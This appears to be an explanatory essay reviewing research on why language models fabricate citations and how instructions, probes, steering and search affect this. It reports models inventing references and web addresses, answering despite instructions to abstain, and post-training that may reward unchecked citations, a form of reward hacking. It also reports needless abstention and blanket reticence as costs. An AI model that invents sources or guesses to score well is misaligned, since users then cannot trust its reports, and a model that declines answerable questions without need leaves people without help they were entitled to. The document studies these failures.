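Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, took an idea from police work. Detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions, such as what the suspect was holding, because people who didn't see it are unlikely to give the same description. The researchers questioned a language model in a similar way:

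1. The model lists titles of papers on a subject.
2. In three separate sessions, the researchers ask the same model who wrote one of these papers. No session has the earlier answers in its context.
3. The model compares the answers in pairs and estimates how far the names overlap, from 0 to 100 percent.
4. The average overlap is the paper's score, and a high score counts as evidence that the paper is real.

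One of their examples is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When they asked whether such a paper existed, the model answered yes. When they asked who wrote it, the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

Agrawal and colleagues tested six models on 1,000 titles each, all from computer science, and searched the web for the exact titles to find out which were real. GPT-4 had the lowest share of invented titles, 46.8 percent. To measure how well the scores separated real titles from invented ones, the researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It has a simple meaning. If one picks a real and an invented paper at random, the AUROC is the probability that the real one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

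AUROC = P(real scores higher) + ½ × P(both score the same)

The area under the ROC curve is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance, and 1 for a score that ranks every real paper above every invented one.

For GPT-4, the question about authors scored 0.878. Asking ten times whether the paper existed and counting the yes answers did about as well, at 0.887. A test of this quality might catch 80 percent of invented references and wrongly flag 20 percent of real ones. In a list of 100 references with 10 inventions, it would then flag 8 of the inventions and 18 real papers. That is a useful warning, but a user would still have to look the papers up.

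The question about authors worked better than the direct question for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither question worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models. Weak models may lack the information, or these questions may fail to bring it out.

All six models are long out of date, but one of the method's failures is still instructive. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The title suggested a likely pair of authors, so the answers agreed even though the book doesn't exist. The method can also fail on a real paper, when a model can reproduce its title but not its authors.

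### References that recur

Naser's audit of ten models provides newer evidence of the same kind. Each model answered the same requests three times, so Naser could count how often a title recurred.

| How often a title appeared | Share that matched a real paper |
|---|---|
| In one model's answers only | 16.5% |
| In two models' answers | 87.4% |
| In three or more models' answers | 95.6% |
| In one of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
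| In two or three of its runs | 88.9% |

Naser attributes this to the training text, where a real reference has a fixed form that models tend to reproduce. An invented reference has no such form, so it can change from one run to the next.

The differences in the table are probably too large, though, because the audit counted many real papers with distorted details as hallucinated. Models can each distort the same title differently, so one real paper can appear in the table as several inventions that each occur only once. The figures may also include answers that models chose from supplied lists, and models choosing from the same list will often agree regardless of what they can recall.

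Recurrence is also least helpful for obscure sources, where users most need help. A real but little-read article about moss may turn up in only one run. An invented source can recur if many texts repeat it, as they do with the made-up article from Elsevier's formatting example.

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish grounded statements, which have a basis in the training text, from correct ones. Their example is the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains, which is grounded but false. Asking a model about a reference several times tests how firmly it learned that reference in training. For most references, firm learning is good evidence that the paper exists, because people write far more about real papers than about invented ones.

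### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Repeated questions show that a model's answers contain information about what it has learned, but they don't show where this information comes from or whether it affects the first answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this information inside the network.

At each layer, a network represents a token as a list of numbers. The researchers broke these lists down with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns to rebuild each list by adding up a few patterns from a large collection:

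x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of numbers, b is a constant, and each d is a fixed pattern, usually called a feature. Each a is the strength of that feature for the current token, and most are zero. A feature is useful to researchers if the tokens it is active on have something recognisable in common.

Ferrando and colleagues searched for features that separate names a model has facts about from names it doesn't:

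1. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs.
2. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the names in between.
3. For each feature, they compared how often it was active at the end of known names and at the end of unknown ones.
4. They selected the features that separated the two groups well in all four categories, rather than only for films, say.

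One of the selected features is active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another is active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the network's middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect what the model does. They used a technique called steering, which adds a multiple of a feature to the network's activity while it processes a question. Without steering, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model declined some questions about unknown names. With the unknown-name feature added, it declined almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. With the known-name feature added, it invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined. The known-name feature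 reduced refusals only slightly overall, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The steering also affected how the network looks up facts. Some parts of its attention mechanism extract facts about a name and pass them to the point where the answer begins, and they normally give more weight to known names. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this weight even for names the model knew. The researchers had found both features in the base model, before any chat post-training. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the model to use an existing signal to decide when to decline to answer.

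### How a familiar name can lead to an invention

Anthropic's researchers found a similar arrangement in Claude, which they present in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025). It works roughly like this:

1. A group of features that leads to answers like "I don't know" is active by default.
2. When the network recognises a name, its known-entity features become active and suppress the default.
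3. With the default suppressed, the model goes on to answer the question.

The arrangement works well when the model recognises a name and has stored the fact that the user wants. It can fail when the model recognises the name but has not stored the fact. The known-entity features still suppress the default, and the model produces an unsupported answer. Anthropic's researchers suspect that hallucinations often arise this way.

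Suppose a user asks for a paper on road salt by a well-known moss specialist. The specialist's name may have appeared often enough in training for the network to recognise it, but the titles of their papers too rarely for it to store them. On this account, recognising the name turns off the network's default of declining to answer, and the network produces a title that suits the name. Asking about a less famous author would have been safer, because the default would have stayed on.

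*Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* follows up on this work, which it says was done in the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports that, in Arabic, Gemma 2 2B recognized the Eiffel Tower but confidently placed it in Dubai. Steering with the entity features still worked in this case, so the features evidently respond to how familiar a name is, not to whether the model's stored information about it is accurate.

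This matters more for references than for basketball players, because a reference combines several names. The surname, the journal and the subject may all be familiar to the model even if no such paper exists. None of these experiments tested for a feature that responds to the combination, and recognizing the parts could even make the model more likely to invent a source.

### A probe trained on citations

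Naboulsi tested whole citations with probes. The model was Tülu-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the main experiment had four steps:

1. The model had answered 900 questions under four different prompts, and a mostly automatic procedure had checked whether the works it cited exist. Without those that remained unverifiable, there were 4,587 citations, of which 2,363 were fabricated and 2,224 real.
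2. Naboulsi ran the answers through the network again and recorded the activity at one of its middle layers. Averaging over all the tokens of a citation gave one list of numbers, h.
3. About half of the citations served to train the probe, a logistic regression. It learns a weight for each number in h and a constant b, and turns the weighted sum into a probability: P(fabricated) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Only the probe changes in training, while the network stays as it was.
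4. The probe then scored the other half, which came from different questions, so it couldn't succeed by remembering which questions had produced inventions.

The probe's AUROC was 0.886, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen fabricated citation a higher probability of being fabricated than a randomly chosen real one about 89% of the time.

Naboulsi had planned a different test as the main one. It used a probe for truthfulness in general, trained on 4,026 true and false statements from two collections of quiz and science questions. The probe scored 0.947 on new statements from these collections but 0.434 on citations. When Naboulsi shuffled the labels and retrained the probe 20 times, the scores on citations ranged from 0.398 to 0.625. The score of 0.434 was therefore within the range of chance, and its being below 0.5 is not evidence that the probe confused true with false.

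| Probe | AUROC on citations |
|---|---|
| Trained on real and fabricated citations | 0.886 |
| The same probe, on hard questions only | 0.895 |
| Trained on true and false statements | 0.434 |
| Trained on the difficulty of the question | 0.522 |

The last row is a control for question difficulty. The model might invent more sources when questions are hard, and a probe could then succeed just by detecting difficulty. Naboulsi measured difficulty by how often the related base model cited anything in four attempts at the question. A probe trained to predict this measure hardly separated fabricated citations from real ones. The measure is crude because it uses only four attempts, but the citation probe also did well among the hard questions alone, which asked about obscure or nonexistent works.

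Wording is another possible explanation. Invented references are worded slightly differently from real ones, and a program can detect the differences without access to the network. Naser trained a classifier on 27 textual properties of references, such as the number of authors and the length of the title. It reached an AUROC of 0.876, and an average of 0.834 for models whose references it had not seen in training. "Et al." appeared in 5 percent of the invented references and 22 percent of the real ones.

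Naboulsi's probe uses the network's activity on the citation's words, so it might rely on the same clues, and the reported controls don't rule this out. The two scores come from different data, and a simpler classifier trained on the same 27 properties reached only 0.726, so the similarity between 0.886 and 0.876 may be a coincidence. Training a classifier on the wording of the 4,587 citations would help settle this. If it did as well as the probe, there would be no reason to think the probe had detected more than style.

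Some of the labels are also wrong. An AI model with web search assigned many of them, and in a hand check, 12 of 60 works it had classed as fabricated were real. If these mistakes mostly affected obscure works, the probe may partly have learned to separate obscure works from well-known ones.

It is also unclear how the result carries over to larger models. Naboulsi had planned the main test for a model with 70 billion parameters, but had no budget left for it and used a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter model. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found signals in them that a question is unanswerable. A classifier built on such signals also worked in models with up to 35 billion parameters. But these signals were about questions, and they don't show whether a model distinguishes the real references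 in its answer from the invented ones.

### From a readable signal to knowledge

Naboulsi claims only that a probe can read a signal correlated with fabrication from this one model, and declines to say that the model "knows" a citation is fake. Agrawal and colleagues go further, concluding that GPT-4 can in a sense be said to "know" (their quotation marks) when it is hallucinating a reference.

An analogy with trees supports the more cautious view. A person who has learned to count rings can tell a tree's age from its trunk, but nobody would say that the tree knows its age. Naboulsi's probe likewise learned what to look for from more than 2,000 examples, whose labels came from outside the network. The experiment doesn't show that the network itself uses the difference. The recordings also cover the whole citation, so they don't show that the signal was there early enough for the model to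 leave the citation out.

The failure of the truthfulness probe is weak evidence for the same conclusion. If the network represented its invented citations as false in the way it represents false statements, a probe trained on false statements should have detected them. The evidence is weak because a citation is a fragment rather than a statement, and the network may represent the two differently. Naboulsi specified before the experiment that a poor score would mean only that this probe doesn't transfer to citations.

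The analogy with trees fits the experiments on names less well. Steering changed whether the model answered or declined, so the signal there affects the network's own output. GPT-4 could also answer fairly reliably when asked directly whether a paper existed, without researchers using a probe or having access to its internal activity. A tree can't use the information in its rings in any comparable way. If knowing only requires having information and being able to use it in one's answers, GPT-4 knew something about which of its references were real.

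Agrawal and colleagues inferred that models invent sources at least partly because of how they generate text, and not only because of what they have learned. This is plausible, because the same parameters produced both the invented title and the answers that revealed it was invented. However, GPT-4 gave those answers only when questioned, after it had written the title.

People can also fail to use information they have. Lindsay and Johnson's participants neglected what they remembered about where they had come across an object when they weren't asked for that information. We would say that these participants could have known better. Similarly, a model that invents a reference may have had information that counted against that reference. Nguyen and colleagues report that the models they studied leaned towards answering 27 percent of unanswerable questions despite their internal signals.

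People can use a feeling of knowing more flexibly, however. Someone who feels they know a title can say so, bet on it, or spend another ten minutes trying to remember the author. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering the features involved in recognising names changed these answers only slightly, but strongly affected whether the model declined a question. The researchers caution that recognising names need not involve any other form of self-knowledge.

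Even if a model used such a signal in everything it wrote, the signal would not show whether a source exists. Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles even though the songs were real, as would be expected if the features respond to what training has made familiar. A person's feeling of knowing has the same limitation. The participants who felt they knew the answer to a sum because its numbers were familiar made much the same mistake as GPT-4 did when it attributed an invented book to Hillier and Lieberman.

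A researcher may also remember having held a paper, which is much better evidence that it exists than a familiar title. None of these experiments looked for anything comparable in a model. Without search, the models tested here could at best follow a rule of citing only works familiar from training, which is slightly different from the rule the user gave them. This would prevent many inventions, but it would also leave out real papers that few people have written about.

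## When a model leaves the citation out

A model that has some information about which papers are familiar from training could use it to leave out doubtful references. Researchers can test whether the instruction not to invent sources makes a model do this by asking the model the same questions with and without it and comparing the answers.

### Told to prefer uncertainty

Naboulsi ran the closest direct test of the source rule, in the same study as the probe for fabricated citations. Twelve open models without search answered 900 questions about case law, medicine and other academic subjects. Each model answered each question under four different prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about obscure ones, and a third were about works Naboulsi had made up. Naboulsi discarded any made-up work that closely resembled an entry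 in one of four databases.

One prompt contained only the question. Another added that a model not certain that a specific source exists should "say so plainly rather than guessing -- uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation". The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| What the question concerned | Question alone | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
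| A well-known work | 16.2 | 11.4 |
| An obscure work | 29.4 | 8.2 |
| No real source | 55.0 | 13.9 |

The two prompts differed only in the added sentence, so that sentence caused the drop. The models as a group pass the test of whether the instruction itself makes a difference. It is less clear which part of the sentence mattered, because Naboulsi did not include a comparison prompt that only urged caution. A model might cite less after any mention of guessing or mistakes.

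Three of the twelve models were base models, which rarely cite anything and so lower every figure in the table, but they can't account for the drop. With the instruction, the nine post-trained models fabricated sources in at most about 19 percent of their answers to questions with no real source, even assuming the base models fabricated none. The instruction also helped some models far more than others.

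The experiment measured only whether models left citations out. Naboulsi counted every answer without citations as free of fabrication, whether the model wrote that it knew of no source or confidently described a court case that never happened. The test was also easier than the request for three papers about moss, because none of the prompts combined the instruction not to invent sources with a request for citations.

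### Which citations disappeared

A model can reduce its fabricated citations in two ways. It can leave out the references it would have invented and keep the real ones (selective omission), or it can cite less of everything (general reticence). A model that never cited anything would never break the rule against inventing sources, but it would be useless for finding literature.

The instruction made the models much more reticent. The share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7 to 31.9 percent. Naboulsi's totals also allow a rough estimate of how many real citations the models lost:

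1. Averaged over the three equal groups of questions, 33.5 percent of the answers to the question alone contained a fabricated citation. That leaves 67.7 − 33.5 = 34.2 percent that cited something without fabricating.
2. With the instruction, 11.2 percent contained a fabricated citation, which leaves 31.9 − 11.2 = 20.7 percent.
3. If the models had simply become more reticent, both kinds of answer would have shrunk in the same proportion, to 31.9 ÷ 67.7, or 47 percent of their earlier number.
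4. If the models had selected perfectly, every answer with a fabricated citation would have lost its citations, and every other answer would have kept them.

| Answers per 100 | Question alone | If purely reticent | If perfectly selective | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a fabricated citation | 33.5 | 15.8 | 0 | 11.2 |
| With citations, none fabricated | 34.2 | 16.1 | 34.2 | 20.7 |
| Without citations | 32.3 | 68.1 | 65.8 | 68.1 |

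The total number of answers without citations would be almost the same under selection and reticence, so the other two rows are needed to tell them apart. The number of answers with fabricated citations fell by about two thirds, and the number with sound citations fell by about two fifths. The models therefore selected to some extent, but the result is closer to pure reticence than to perfect selection.

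The models may have been more selective than this, because Naboulsi's procedure wrongly labelled some real works as fabricated, which makes the two kinds of answer look more alike than they are.

The instruction cut fabrication by 29 percent for questions about well-known works, 72 percent for obscure ones and 75 percent where no source existed. Pure reticence would have cut it by about 53 percent in every group, so these figures also suggest selection. The models held back most on unfamiliar subjects, as they would if they were using a familiarity signal like the one Ferrando and colleagues found for names. They probably also left out many real but obscure works, though Naboulsi doesn't report how often the models cited anything in each group.

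A model that leaves out real citations hasn't necessarily failed to follow the instruction. A careful scholar without a library, told to name only sources they are certain of, would also leave out some real papers, but nearly all the papers they did name would exist. With the instruction, about 35 percent of the answers that still cited something contained a fabricated citation, compared with 49 percent without it. These fabrications are stronger evidence than the missing citations that the models weren't following the instruction carefully.

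Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, found a smaller cost in a much smaller test. Three older OpenAI models answered 50 questions, most of them with a passage of text to draw on. In ten cases the passage contained the answer. In the other forty it was missing, unhelpful or contradictory, and the model should have abstained. A system prompt that told the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient had these effects:

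| Model | Wrongly answered, no instruction | Wrongly answered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |

With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also abstained needlessly on one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true rate could be much lower or higher than 10 percent.

Hintsanen's instruction is also easier to follow than the source rule. A model can often tell whether the passage in its context contains an answer, but a closed-book model has no comparable text to check a reference against. In a further test with 100 questions and no passages, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time when told to. Abstaining was the only correct response, so a model that refused every question would also have scored perfectly.

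Hintsanen also tried a separate program that blocks an answer when the evidence for it seems weak. The program gives each answer three scores from 0 to 1: how well three attempts agree (A), how little the answer changes when the question is reworded (P), and how many of its words come from the passage (C). It blocks the answer if

1 − (A + P + C) / 3 > 0.55

This program never blocked an answer to an answerable question. But when two sources contradicted each other, it let through 70 percent of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because the models kept choosing the same side. The instruction prevented all of these errors, so a consistency check and an instruction to abstain can catch different mistakes.

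### The opposite request

Asking for citations has the opposite effect. When another of Naboulsi's prompts added "Please answer with at least two academic citations supporting your claim" and specified a format, the estimated share of the post-trained models' answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34.2 to 73.7 percent.

Longer answers leave more room for citations, so the remaining prompt asked for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources. With this prompt, about 45 percent of the post-trained models' answers contained a fabricated citation. Asking for citations therefore raised the rate by about 28 percentage points beyond the effect of length.

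Part of the rise comes from how Naboulsi counted. An answer counts as fabricating if it contains even one fabricated citation, and the request raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48 across all twelve models. This may also explain a surprising result for well-known works, where the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 16.2 to 44.9 percent. A model that could name the famous work may have had no second source and invented one.

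The three base models' estimated rate, by contrast, fell from 9.0 to 0.8 percent, mostly because they stopped citing altogether. Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which behaved like the post-trained models. Its rate rose from 47.8 to 71.7 percent. Naboulsi has no explanation for this.

Asking for three papers and adding the rule against inventing sources each had a large effect on its own. No prompt contained both requests, so the results don't show what happens when a user combines them.

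### More training, more citations

Naboulsi also compared the same models at successive stages of training. The table gives the percentage of answers with a fabricated citation, averaged over all four prompts. Both Tülu-3 families start from Llama 3.1 base models.

| Family | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference alignment | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B | 3.3 | 34.1 | 49.4 | 48.9 |
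| Tülu-3 8B | 9.4 | 35.6 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Tülu-3 70B | 9.0 | 28.5 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

Base models fabricate few citations largely because they cite little, so the increase after post-training doesn't by itself show that post-training makes models less truthful about sources. Among answers that cite something, the share with a fabricated citation hardly changed between the base model and the final release for OLMo-2 (62 and 63 percent) or Tülu-3 70B (48 percent for both). It rose clearly only in Tülu-3 8B, from 44 to 65 percent. For OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 70B, post-training mainly made the models cite more often, and their citations were about as unreliable as before.

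Naboulsi set out to test whether fabricated citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Raters who prefer answers with sources but don't look them up would encourage fabrication.

To see whether such a rater would favour the post-trained models, Naboulsi built a simple program that scored only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format, without checking whether the works exist. It favoured the final release of OLMo-2 over the base model in 86 percent of 3,600 pairs of answers. Among pairs with the same number of citations, the figure was 52 percent, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The scores therefore rose with the number of citations and hardly depended on how convincing they looked.

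This shows that a careless rater could reward fabrication. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because the study didn't change the rewards during training. Post-trained models are also better at doing what users ask, and a model that complies with "cite sources" but can't check them will invent some even if training never rewarded invention.

Two other results make the reward explanation less likely. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where an honest answer is least impressive, but it did not. Most of the rise had also happened by the end of instruction tuning, which involves no rewards. Developers may still have chosen the example responses for that tuning because they looked well sourced.

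### Why guessing pays

There is also a more general explanation, which applies to any question a model can't answer with certainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, develop their earlier argument that most tests of language models reward guessing. These tests usually give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected scores are:

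answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

Answering is better whenever p is above zero, however unlikely the answer is to be right. The calculation changes if a wrong answer costs L points:

answering: p − (1 − p) × L

abstaining: 0

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of naming the right paper. If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, a guess earns 0.3 points on average. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model should abstain, which earns zero. In general, if a model has probability p of being right and a wrong answer loses L points, it should answer only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). This threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of one point, 75 percent for three points and 90 percent for nine.

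Test scores affect models indirectly. Developers use them to choose between training data, methods and finished models, so they can unintentionally select models that guess. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test with short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

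The argument explains why guessing would persist, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from test scores. Invention is still avoidable because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model can always abstain when it is uncertain.

People respond to the same incentives. Students guess in exams that don't penalise wrong answers, but this doesn't show that they can't follow an instruction to leave doubtful answers blank. A better test is whether they stop guessing when the scoring changes. Kalai and colleagues ran this kind of test on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a sentence to each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions stating how much credit an abstention would earn, and the models abstained more often as the credit increased.

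However, the models didn't adjust enough. When the credit was equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering nothing. As in Naboulsi's experiment, an instruction moved the models in the right direction but left many unjustified answers.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. It reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the number of correct answers and so lowered accuracy. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the score at every penalty. A developer who looks only at accuracy therefore has a reason to reject a method that makes a model more reliable.

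### Early pushes and late corrections

Incentives in development don't explain what happens inside a network when it answers a question it should decline. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that make the difference. They started from a quantity they call the commit-abstain margin, measured just before the model writes its first token:

margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

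The scores are the numbers the software converts into probabilities. Abstaining tokens begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and all others count as answering tokens. A positive margin means the model favours an answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to write in 97.6 percent of cases, so the first token is a good guide to the whole response.

On average, the ten models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 11 percent for the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 and 41 percent for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

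The margin is useful because it is a sum. Each component of the network adds something to it or takes something away:

margin = constant + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …

A positive v pushes towards an answer and a negative v towards abstention. To find the components that influence this choice, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one an adjustable gate that can weaken its output or shut it off. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to close all the gates, and in a separate run, pressure to open them all. The components whose gates resisted this pressure were the ones that influenced the choice. They made up about 5 percent of all components in a typical model, and the researchers call them the commit-abstain circuit.

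Components that push towards an answer tend to come in earlier layers, and those that push towards abstention in later ones. When a model correctly abstained, the running total of these pushes towards answering still rose through the first 80 percent of the layers, then dropped sharply. When it wrongly answered, the drop came later and was too small. All of these layers run in a single pass through the network, so the pattern doesn't show a model considering an answer and then doubting it.

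The researchers then changed the strength of these components to see whether the answers changed too:

| Components strengthened up to threefold | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those that push towards an answer | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Those that push towards abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Strengthening either the abstention components or the answering components reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Strengthening the abstention components made the models abstain more often without making them better at choosing when to abstain. Even when the researchers multiplied these components by 1,000, the models still answered some unanswerable questions, whereas multiplying the answering components by ten almost eliminated needless abstention.

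When the researchers removed the components that push towards an answer, the models switched from abstaining to answering much more often than the reverse. This doesn't fit the picture of two opposing groups. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, so without them the network has little basis for abstaining.

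The networks contained enough information to abstain more selectively than they did. The researchers trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components and used it to decide when to abstain. Needless abstention fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent, and the share of correct decisions rose by 12.2 percentage points to 81.4 percent. The classifier also outperformed the models on two sets of questions it hadn't been trained on. However, like Naboulsi's probe, it had learned from labelled examples, so this doesn't show that the models use the information in the same way.

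These findings may not carry over to a list of references, because the margin concerns only the first token, where a model starts either to answer or to decline. A reply about moss could rightly begin with two real papers before the model has to decide whether to leave out the third.

### Accurate models that guess, reticent models that don't

Most of the models in these experiments are small or have been overtaken by newer ones. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers current models. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The models had no search or other tools. The prompt told them to answer only if they were confident, and that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. This instruction is similar to the source rule, though the questions asked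 for short facts rather than references.

The test's main measure of guessing is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. A model that answers most questions correctly can therefore have a high rate and still give few wrong answers, and a model that declines every question has a rate of zero.

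Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at the launch that Anthropic's models led the overall ranking because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models owed their positions to higher accuracy. The numbers of wrong answers in this table follow from the published accuracy and hallucination rates:

| Model, 2025 version of the test | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
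|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |

GPT-5 answered 39 questions in 100 correctly and 49 wrongly, each more than twice the figure for Claude 4.5 Haiku. By the standard of the instruction, Claude 4.5 Haiku did better, because it mostly declined when it couldn't answer correctly. Someone who can easily check the answers might still prefer GPT-5, but someone who can't would find its correct answers hard to use, because they couldn't tell them from the wrong ones.

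Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, shows how much the best models have improved. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with 49 percent for GPT-5 on the earlier questions.

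Claude Fable 5.2 makes fewer errors mainly because it knows more. It failed to answer about 21 questions in 100 correctly. It gave wrong answers to about 12 of those 21, so its hallucination rate is still over 50 percent. If the newer version kept the original instruction, the most accurate current model breaks that instruction in more than half of the cases where it should abstain. These cases are probably also the hardest to recognise, since only the most difficult questions are left.

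Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent. Their net scores are no higher than 64, which is the lowest of the three Claude Fable 5.2 scores at the top of the ranking. Each Gemini model must therefore have answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly, fewer than Claude Fable 5.2, and declined or only partly answered most of the rest.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require a large or knowledgeable model. The next lowest rate, 8 percent, belongs to a small model, LFM3-1.7B. A low rate also doesn't show that a model abstains selectively. To test that, researchers would have to make the models answer the questions they had declined and count how many they got right. If Gemini 4 Carbon got almost none right, it had mostly declined questions it couldn't answer, but if it got many right, its low rate would be partly due to general reticence,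 like that of Naboulsi's models when they left out sound citations.

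## What changes when the model can search

A closed-book model must rely on what it learned in training to decide which references to leave out. Once a model can query an index and open and read a page, the word "find" in the source rule applies in its ordinary sense. If a search turns up nothing, that is a reason to leave the citation out, however familiar the title seems.

### From query to citation

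Suppose a chatbot with web search gets the request for three papers on road salt and wall moss. It can go wrong at any of these steps:

1. Deciding to search. The model either generates a search command or answers from its parameters, and it may skip the search for a paper that it recalls wrongly.
2. Query. It may search for "moss" when the relevant papers use the word "bryophytes".
3. Results. The index may not include the right paper, or may list a page that has since disappeared.
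4. Choice. The model may pick a similar paper, or pick one when none of the results fits.
5. Reading. A paywall or an unreadable file may leave it with only an abstract or a few lines from the results.
6. Citation. As it writes out the claim and the reference, it may change an author's name or add a claim that the paper doesn't make.

Models that can search still make errors in references, even when the user names the paper. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and author names for each of 931 papers and asked for full references. Only 50.9 percent of the references were correct in every field, though most of the faulty fields were missing, not invented. The models got 92.7 percent of fields right for famous papers, but 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Between the same two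 groups, the share of correct page numbers fell from 93.2 to 41.4 percent.

The models probably still filled in many details from their parameters, since a paper's fame should have mattered less if they had only copied what they found. But search indexes also cover new papers less well, which may explain part of the effect. The companies' interfaces don't show whether a model copied a detail or recalled it.

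Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether language models reject all the results they are given when none is right. Six models read passages from American court opinions and had to pick which of five rulings the court had cited a case for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, the correct answer was a sixth option, that none of the listed rulings was right. The models picked one of the five in 38 to 86 percent of these passages. They were inexpensive and ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may do better. But the tested models were explicitly allowed to choose none of the five, just as the source rule allows a model to choose none of its search results when some papers are on salt and others are on moss but none are on both.

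### Addresses of pages that never existed

Rao and colleagues, who found invented web addresses in the answers of all ten systems they compared, worked with answers that other researchers had collected to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Eight of the systems were language models with web search. The other two were deep research agents, which search many times and write a long report. The researchers separated invented addresses from dead links as follows:

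1. A program extracted every address and tried to open it.
2. If the site refused access, as publishers often do with automated visitors, the address didn't count as broken. When the researchers opened 383 such addresses from another set of answers in a real browser, all but 0.3 percent led to working sites.
3. The program counted a broken address as a dead link if the Wayback Machine had a copy from any date, and as invented if it had none.

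| System | Addresses | Dead links | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the test can also overcount, because the Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages. All ten systems are one or two generations old.

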